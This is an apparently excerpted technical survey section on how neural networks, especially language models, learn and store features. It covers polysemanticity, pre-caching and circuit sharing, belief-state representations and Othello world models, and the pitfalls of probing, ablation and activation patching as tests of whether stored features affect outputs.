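Unrelated features can also end up in the same neuron by accident. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and bridges. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that polysemantic neurons also arise by chance when there are enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. When the weights are randomly initialized, one neuron may happen to respond to two features more than any other neuron does, and training then strengthens both responses.

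One cause of shared neurons is regularization, a penalty that keeps weights or activations small. Suppose the loss increases each useful weight by 10 per cent per step, while the penalty subtracts 0.01 from every weight. A weight of 0.2 then gains 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, but a weight of 0.05 loses 0.005. Strong connections grow and weak ones disappear, so each feature ends up represented by the neuron that responded to it most at the start. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce shared neurons.

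With m neurons, the chance that two given features start out strongest on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of pairs that start out sharing a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 256 features, this is about 127 in a layer of 256 neurons and 8 in a layer of 4,096. Not all of these pairs will keep sharing a neuron, because sharing causes errors when two features often occur together, and the gradient can then separate them. Sharing may persist between features that almost never occur together, since it causes little error.

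The same kind of amplification can also keep features apart, as it does with the subclasses in the four-cluster model from the previous section.

Features that share a polysemantic neuron do not always interfere with each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that features with orthogonal directions can be spread across several neurons. For example, if one feature lies along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, yet a linear readout can separate the features perfectly. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), some of the apparent overlap in language models may come from the words themselves. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may simply be responding to the word "bank".

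Accidental sharing and feature contamination can both leave small mixtures of features in the weights, which an attacker may be able to exploit, as a later section discusses. Widening a layer should reduce accidental sharing but not feature contamination. Doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of chance coincidences, while the push of 0.25 towards a background feature stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' theorems hold even for layers with far more neurons than features.

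## Features language models learn for later or other positions in a text

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, using the same weights each time, and attention lets each position use the representations at earlier ones. A feature that does not help with the prediction at one position may therefore lower the loss at another. An image classifier gives only one answer per image, so a feature that does not affect that answer is unused.

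### Three routes from the loss to a feature

Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions. Let Lⱼ be the loss for predicting token j + 1 from position j. Rofin and colleagues pick one layer and one position, i, and divide the gradient of the total loss into three parts:

- Direct learning comes from the loss on the next token, Lᵢ, by way of the representation at position i.
- Pre-caching comes from the losses at later positions, which draw on the representation at position i through attention.
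- Circuit sharing comes from every path that bypasses the representation at position i. It still changes that representation, because all positions use the same weights.

To separate the parts, one can calculate the gradient of each loss again while treating the representation at position i as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. If Lⱼ* stands for the loss treated in this way, then

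- direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*
- pre-cached = the sum of ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ* over every position j except i
- shared = the sum of ∇Lⱼ* over every position j

When the three are added, the starred terms cancel and leave the full gradient, so the division omits nothing.

A model with two positions and one weight, w, shows how this works. Suppose the representations are r₁ = wx₁ and r₂ = wx₂. The first prediction can use only r₁, and the second can use both. Seen from position 1, the gradient is

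∂L/∂w = x₁ ∂L₁/∂r₁ + x₁ ∂L₂/∂r₁ + x₂ ∂L₂/∂r₂,

where the terms are direct, pre-cached and shared, in that order. If r₁ does not affect the first prediction, the direct term is zero. In the dog-and-cat classifier with the readout (1, 0), a zero of this kind left the weights for breed with no gradient from the loss. Here w still changes as long as the second prediction depends on r₁ or r₂.

Circuit sharing can only spread a feature that is already useful at some position. Pre-caching can also produce features that never help predict the next token at their own position, such as an intermediate result used in a calculation at a later position.

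### Blocking the routes

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and a way to prevent it, called myopic training. In myopic training, later positions attend to earlier ones as usual, but no gradient flows back through that connection. Later positions can still use breadcrumbs, which is Wu and colleagues' term for features that the model computed for the next token and that happen to be useful again later.

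In one synthetic task, the features that help a network at its current position are not enough for later positions. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. It must output x if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer transformer can do this by computing and storing sin(10x) at every position, then adding up the stored values when the switch is on. The sine does not help at the position where the network computes it. If the switch is on only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that a given sine is not used at any of the next ten positions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

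Normally trained networks computed sin(10x) anyway. A linear probe found it after the first layer, and the probe could not have derived it from x alone because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated. With the switch on 1 per cent of the time, the normal network had a scaled error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always outputting zero. A feature can therefore be worth computing at every position even if most copies of it are never used.

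Rofin and colleagues add untied training to block circuit sharing. It uses one set of weights for the positions before a chosen point and a separate set for the positions after it. If training is also myopic, the weights for the early positions receive gradients only from early predictions.

They tested the four combinations on sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten predictable ones, with a vocabulary of three tokens. In the Majority task, the second half repeats whichever token was most frequent in the first. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats whichever token most often immediately followed "A". The table gives accuracy on the first predictable token.

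| Task | Normal training | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Majority hardly needs stored features, because a single attention layer can count the raw tokens when the count is needed. In Conditioned Majority, the network has to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and then count the marked ones. The marks do not help predict the next token at any position, so without pre-caching no gradient trains the network to produce them, and circuit sharing has no learned marks to spread to other positions.

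No feature can help predict the next token in the random half of either task. Probes could still recover the most frequent token so far from the Majority networks, and whether the previous token was "A" from the Conditioned Majority networks. The probes performed worst when both routes were blocked and improved when either was unblocked.

Blocking a route produces a different network, so Rofin and colleagues also trace features through ordinary training. They train a network, fit a probe, and then repeat the run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the repeat, they calculate how far each route's part of the gradient moves the probe's reading towards its value in the finished network. They add these movements over all steps to get the route's influence on the feature. In Majority, most of the influence during the random half came from circuit sharing, meaning that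 the network counted early because it needed the same weights to count later.

### How much pre-caching matters in ordinary text

Text is less clear-cut than these tasks because much of what helps predict one word also helps predict the next. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on short excerpts from children's stories. The models' loss was 2.53 with pre-caching and 3.29 without it, roughly equivalent to choosing among 13 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively.

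The probed grammatical features did not account for the gap. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching did. The exception was how far through the original story a token came, which the model had to infer from the excerpt. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did.

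Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller gap. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on short passages, and its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got 94 per cent of the benefit of context, all of it from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching also did little harm to the normal model's next-token predictions. A second model that took its earlier representations from the normal one, and so could use all its computation to predict the next token, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

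The two gaps, 0.76 and 0.12, are hard to compare because the models differed in size, data and length of training. Size alone would suggest the opposite pattern, with a larger gap in GPT-2 than in the much smaller story models. When Wu and colleagues trained versions of Pythia with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found that pre-caching mattered more in the larger models.

Repeating the training of a large model in order to trace its features would be too expensive. For Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues therefore use a ratio that requires only the finished model. They remove a feature at one position, i, and measure how much the model's predictions change there and afterwards. If dⱼ is the change in the prediction of token j, measured by KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), the ratio is

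Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁.

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by 0.10 in total, Q is 5. Under simplifying assumptions, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence for small changes to the finished model. It does not show what happened earlier in training.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a representation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The ratio Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, as expected for a feature that mainly affects the next word. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code had the highest Q. Values that large mean that removing the feature hardly changed the next prediction. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes,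 and artificially strengthening the high-Q features made the model produce more code and punctuation.

Rofin and colleagues had first set aside 1,819 of the 16,384 features, about 11 per cent, because removing them had little effect on any of the later tokens tested. These features are better candidates for detail that the model does not use, although they might affect tokens further on in the text.

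### Whether pre-caching explains look-ahead

Researchers can often predict tokens several places ahead from a language model's current representation. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching, which prepares information for later use, explains this. They trained a linear map from Gemma 2's representations to tokens up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which features the map relied on. If pre-caching were responsible, high-Q features should have mattered most. Direct features contributed more, as the correlation between a feature's Q and its importance to the map was negative at every distance.

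This supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In a passage about cooking, for example, the features that make "oven" likely as the next word also make it likely three words later. But the test measures typical behavior across ordinary text and detects only what a linear map can extract. It could easily miss preparation that happens at a few points, such as the end of a line of verse.

Some apparent planning requires no pre-caching either. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the models produced the article. Removing these features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and strengthening them made the correct choice more likely. Direct learning alone could have produced such a feature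 because, although it represents a later word, it also helps the model choose the next one.

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the rhyme usually comes several words after the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known case, which Lindsey and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model normally finished the couplet with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its features for "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead.

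Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in open models. In the largest model of each family they studied, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the next position. They then replaced the representation at a single position, in all layers at once, with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

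| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The other two models also stored it there but used the information at the rhyming word instead. Ma and Rui suggest that attention at the line break may focus on the rhyming word and so copy information about it, whether or not the model later uses the copy. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, but the contrast between the models is too large to be due to chance in sampling within those pairs.

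Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with at least one billion parameters. Adding a vector to the representation at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. In one case, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The models' second lines also led towards the rhyme, since a model given only the second line without its last word still supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance.

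The two sets of results are compatible because Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position worked best for each model, and that position could be the rhyming word itself. Changing the representation of that word may change what the model has to rhyme with, without changing any separately stored plan. The coming rhyme can therefore affect the middle of a line even in models that store no usable plan at the line break. Of these models, Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate for look-ahead that depends on pre-caching, but Ma and Rui studied it after training, so their results cannot show which part of the gradient produced the behaviour.

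### Beliefs about how the text was produced

Another reason to store more than the next token requires is that two situations can look the same now and differ later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this with artificial sources that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. A reader who knows how the source works but cannot see its state can still assign a probability to each state. That list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After each new symbol x, the ideal reader updates it to

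η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾1 makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their sources emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit". Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has these beliefs:

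| Digits read so far | Belief (0, 1, random) | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next digit, so a network trained only on that prediction could merge them without any immediate loss. However, they lead to different predictions one step later.

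The main test used a source that emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The source has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-digit prediction. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its output, then fitted a linear map from the network's representations to the belief states. The distances between belief states inside the network closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next digit.

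The last layer, which feeds the readout, represented those distinctions poorly. The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. With another source, whose belief states mostly lead to different predictions, the arrangement was still clear in the last layer. This is what one would expect if the final layers keep mainly what the next prediction requires.

A recurrent network, which carries a single state forward through the text, provably must keep these distinctions to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead, so the proof does not settle whether transformers must keep them too. Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis that their results support. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-digit task without representing belief states linearly, so the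 task does not require the linear arrangement, although training tends to produce it. Either pre-caching or circuit sharing could explain why, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

The sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the researchers did not test whether the networks used the belief states. Work on more realistic text has made partial progress. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text generated with eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A linear map could recover a noisy version of the ideal beliefs from the model. However, a control model exposed to the same eight states could also identify the current one after enough text, so the result may partly reflect recognising the current state rather than tracking how the states follow one another. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*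 (2026) searched an existing language model for similar arrangements and found only one for which both prediction and intervention supported the interpretation.

### Why an Othello model tracks discs it does not need

In a game such as Othello, where nothing is hidden, the belief state is the board. Rofin and colleagues call a disc useful at a given move if flipping its colour would change the set of legal moves. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict moves in random games and measured how much each route contributed to the model's representation of useful and useless discs. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. A positive number means the route helped the feature develop.

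| Route | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the influence of direct learning cannot be distinguished from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing clearly helped. Circuit sharing probably contributed most, since the midpoint of its interval is more than three times that of pre-caching. The model tracks a disc that does not matter now largely because the same weights track discs that matter at other moments.

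Useless discs still received less support overall, and probes decoded them less accurately than useful ones. The difference grew in the later layers, which are closer to the next prediction. These measurements come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The balance between the routes also varied considerably during a game, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

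### When weakly stored detail fails

These results help explain a disagreement about whether Othello models learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learn its layout. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a model relies on the board when it learns something new.

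Researchers took a transformer whose preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time and fine-tuned copies of it on 100 datasets, each containing 100 boards with random yes-or-no labels. After this training, a model that treats two boards as different should often give them different answers. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves, where a higher score means better separation. The four other kinds of network they tested showed the same pattern.

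Boards with the same legal moves tend to differ in the discs that direct learning neglects. The score is probably low because these discs have weaker representations, so a model learning from only 100 examples relies on the stronger features first. Spurious features with large values gain a similar advantage when researchers retrain a readout, as the previous section described.

The transformer had still learned this detail, though. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs on the board, which depends on every disc. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch. With 500 random labels instead of 100, it separated different boards much better (0.853 instead of 0.624 over all pairs). But it also gave less consistent answers when different sequences of moves led to the same board, so more data did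 not simply bring out a clean representation of the game.

The training data matter at least as much as the objective. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared an Othello model trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. Both did well on the usual tests, which check whether a model's moves are legal and whether the board can be decoded from its activations. When the researchers forced some unexpected but legal moves, the model trained on synthetic games went on to play almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players tend to reach a narrow range of positions, so a model trained on their games probably gains less from tracking discs that would matter only in other positions.

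The same study found a similar contrast between two models trained on directions through Manhattan, one on shortest routes and the other on random walks. At test time, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another valid one, and the model had to continue from there. The table shows how often each model still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Training data | Turns replaced: none | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
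|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-route model 91 per cent of the time, and nearly all the model's next turns were legal. Neither result showed that replacing one turn in ten would make most of its routes fail. Shortest routes never include a detour, so training on them gives little reward for learning the information needed to recover from one.

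A model can predict the next token accurately even when it stores nothing useful. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column stays open until it holds 1,000 discs. For most of the game, two boards with different numbers of discs in each column allow the same next moves, and the difference may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of turns later.

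## How to tell whether a stored feature affects the output

A probe can find a feature that the network never uses. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers can check the probe against control labels, remove the feature from the representation, or replace part of the representation with values from another input. Each test gives stronger evidence than the one before, but all of them can mislead.

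### Probes and control labels

A probe may predict a property accurately because the probe has learned it, even if the network's representation doesn't encode it. For example, if the representation identifies each word, a probe for nouns can memorise that "table" and "river" are nouns. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word an arbitrary control label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. If it predicts them almost as well as the real property, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence that the representation encodes that property.

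A probe that passes this check still can't show that the network needed the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with a past-tense main verb. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on past- and present-tense sentences, using different verbs in the probe's training and test data to prevent memorisation. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

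The table compares these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Some networks started with word vectors learned from other text, and others started with random vectors. The figures are for one of the four designs tested. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Property | Learned vectors, property varies | Learned vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varies | Random vectors, property constant |
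|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy hardly depended on whether the property varied in training. Much of the information the probes could read came from the word vectors, but some remained without them. The comparison does not include an untrained network, so random weights may preserve as much of that remainder as trained ones. Tense was unused only in the sense that it never varied in the training data, and the networks might still respond to it when it does vary.

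In a second experiment, the irrelevant property did vary. The network determined whether strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, and a probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks performed the task just as well.

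### Removing the probed directions

To remove a feature, researchers subtract the part of the representation h that lies along the directions the probe reads:

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the dog-and-cat classifier from the first section, removing breed sets h2 to zero. This changes nothing under the readout (1, 0), but under the readout (1, 0.1) it moves the poodle's output from 0.9 to 1. In a larger network, researchers compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

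In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied this test to two-layer transformers trained on balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could also read the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

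The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the researchers removed the distance directions or random ones. Accuracy here means how often the model chose the right closing bracket when the opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
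| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing the depth feature also did not lower accuracy, even with more kinds of bracket or deeper nesting. At each closing bracket, the second layer gave about 98 per cent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. But blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

Depth and distance may still affect the output. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probed directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. With eight directions removed, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78, so the same directions seem to help steer attention. Removing them from the representation probably came too late to matter, because the researchers had fitted their probes to the output of the last layer, after attention had found the matching bracket.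 They report no comparison with random directions for the queries and keys, so general damage may explain part of the drop.

The accuracy measure also covers only the choice between kinds of closing bracket. Depth determines when a sequence may end and when it must close a bracket because it has reached the maximum nesting. Removing depth could change those predictions without affecting measured accuracy.

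Removing a feature to test its effect on the output can understate or overstate that effect. If removal does no damage, the network may have a second copy of the feature, or another component may take over its role. If performance drops, it may be because the altered representation is unlike anything the network normally computes. Removing just two random directions out of 64 lowered these networks' scores by about 20 points.

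### Replacing activations from another input

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with values the network computed on another input. Suppose a model continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". Researchers save part of the model's internal state for "The keys", then run the model on "The key" and insert the saved values. If the model now chooses "are", the replaced part carries information that can determine the verb.

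*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with probing in a vision transformer that counted one to ten black shapes without error. A vision transformer computes a representation for each square of the image and one for an extra position, the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang used pairs of images with different numbers of objects.

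| Part of the network | Probe for the count | Does replacement change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object squares, middle layers | Weak | Yes |
| Object squares, last layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, last layers | Above 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, replacing the representation of an object that was present in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2. A likely explanation for the whole pattern is that attention is still moving information into the CLS token in those layers, which overwrites any change made to that token. By the last layers, the transfer is complete and the object squares no longer affect the answer.

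In the middle layers, the image squares that contain objects do not necessarily hold the count. In one test, the source image had three objects and the target image had one. Copying the representation of the object they shared from the source into the target raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images in one network, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found similar mismatches in language models. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models, which work like the artificial sources in the previous section. They then patched 1,024 pairs of sequences in three increasingly specific ways:

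- They replaced the whole representation at one position and layer.
- They replaced only its part along the eight directions of greatest variation.
- They made the smallest change that would cause a probe to report the other sequence's beliefs about the hidden state.

All three methods could steer the prediction at suitable layers. One source changed state slowly and emitted noisy symbols, so good predictions required evidence from many symbols. For this source, a probe could read the beliefs well in the first three layers, but replacing even the whole representation there did not steer the prediction. Later layers can still draw on the earlier symbols, which may be why the replacement had no lasting effect.

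The same model also encoded a simpler prediction based only on the latest symbol. This prediction was highly decodable for both main sources. Patching it had essentially no effect with the slow, noisy source. With a source whose symbols nearly revealed its state, patching it worked almost as well as patching the ideal beliefs. But for that source, the latest symbol and the ideal beliefs contain almost the same information, so the patch can't show which of them the model used.

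In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the ideal beliefs could be decoded, but even replacing the whole activation with another run's did not produce the prediction those beliefs implied. In the last layer, this replacement necessarily makes the model output the other run's prediction, so the failure suggests that OLMo's ordinary predictions did not follow the beliefs it encoded.

### A direction that only the experiment activates

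Replacing part of a representation can create a combination that the network never computes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can make an unused direction look important. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden numbers,

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x.

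The number h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The number h2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h3 carries information from the input to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on the input 1 while inserting values from a run on the input 3.

| What is replaced | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
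| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction in the last row combines h1 and h2, and the two runs have values of 1/√2 and 3/√2 along it. Patching multiplies the direction by the difference, √2, and adds the result, (1, 1, 0). The variation in h1 therefore makes h2 nonzero. The output changes exactly as it would if the experiment had found the route the network uses, even though h2 is always zero in an ordinary run.

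Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just after John gives something "to", the model prefers "Mary" as the next word. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. In the eighth layer's MLP, a component that processes each position separately, patching along the direction they found removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Yet replacing the MLP's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8 per cent.

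To check for the illusion, the researchers split the direction into two parts, one of them in the null space of the component's output matrix, which has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the model genuinely used the direction, the effect should have survived without the null-space part, but it fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction found in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed a similar test. It removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, which means the model tended to favour the wrong name, and still removed 127.5 per cent after the researchers took out its null-space part.

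Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues later disputed this interpretation, and the three-number network illustrates why. One can describe the same hidden layer with rotated axes, so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the axis that carries the signal and two other axes take the roles of h1 and h2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer such a description would have to mix activations from different components. The null-space test is still useful because it shows whether an effect depends on variation that the next layer discards.

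### Effects larger than the whole representation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain a related puzzle, which is that patching one learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole representation does. Let Δ be the difference between the two representations, and let w record how strongly the output responds to each direction. If the response is roughly linear, then

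- replacing everything changes the output by w · Δ
- replacing only the part along a direction d, of length 1, changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ)
- the largest change any single direction can produce is ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

The effects of replacing each direction in a full perpendicular set add up to the effect of replacing them all at once. Replacing one direction can therefore have a larger effect than replacing them all only if the other directions together shift the output the opposite way.

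For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Replacing everything changes the output by 1. Replacing only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and replacing only the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, replacing everything has no effect, but replacing only the component along the halfway direction changes the output by 0.5, which is the illusion in two dimensions. In the three-number network above, replacing everything raises the output by 2, while replacing only the component along the best single direction would raise it by about 4.2.

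The size of the excess depends on how researchers choose the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran distributed alignment search on 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the representation just before the readout, where replacing everything has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Under the usual training objective, which rewards ever greater confidence in the desired answer, the learned direction's effect exceeded this full effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could do so. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. When the objective was to match the full effect, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3 per cent of it.

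The excess was also common in the six smallest models, where patching the learned direction had a larger effect than whole replacement at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and place in the sentence. At 4,300 combinations, patching the direction changed the output even though whole replacement had no significant effect in the expected direction. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the whole input. Much of the excess disappeared when the researchers held the attention weights fixed, so the patches had worked partly by redirecting attention.

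Replacing the whole activation is a useful reference because it inserts only values the network computed at the same place. It can't isolate a feature, but if changing the activation along a learned direction affects the output much more than replacing all of it, the extra effect comes from the intervention itself.

### How much of the information reaches the answer

Patching tests whether a feature can affect the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, propose a way to measure how much of the stored information the answer reflects. Let V be the correct answer, H the model's last representation and Y the answer it selects. The mutual information I(V; H) is the reduction in uncertainty about V from knowing H. They define

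- available information = I(V; H)
- used information = I(V; Y)
- routing efficiency = used information / available information.

The efficiency lies between 0 and 1, because the model computes Y from H and cannot add information about V on the way.

In the main task, a prompt assigns "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, then asks for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer 20 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were other words from the list of about 50 possible answers. On those errors, a linear probe recovered the right answer from the last representation 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing.

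To turn accuracy into information, Karim and colleagues use a lower bound. With M equally likely answers and an error rate ε,

I(V; Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1),

where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits. The model's highest-scoring word from the list was right 25.5 per cent of the time, which gives at least 0.6 bits of used information. The same formula gives 3.4 bits for the probe's accuracy, but Karim and colleagues treat this only as a rough guide, because they measured it on errors alone.

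Because 0.6 is only a minimum, the two figures do not establish an efficiency of 0.6/3.4. Suppose a model always answers "banana" when the right word is "apple", "cherry" when it is "banana", and so on through the list. The model is wrong every time, yet anyone who knows the pattern can work out the right word from its answer. Showing that a model wastes information requires estimating I(V; Y) directly, which takes account of which wrong answers the model gives.

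Some information also became harder for the probe to read as the distance grew. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy on errors fell to 39 per cent. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model could do the task, but repetition makes more information available as well as making it easier to use.

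*What do your logits know?* also examines the scores that models output for possible next words other than the answer. The researchers showed vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the internal representation identified the object's colour 85 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 14 per cent using only the scores for "Yes" and "No", and 84 per cent using the 30 to 40 highest scores.

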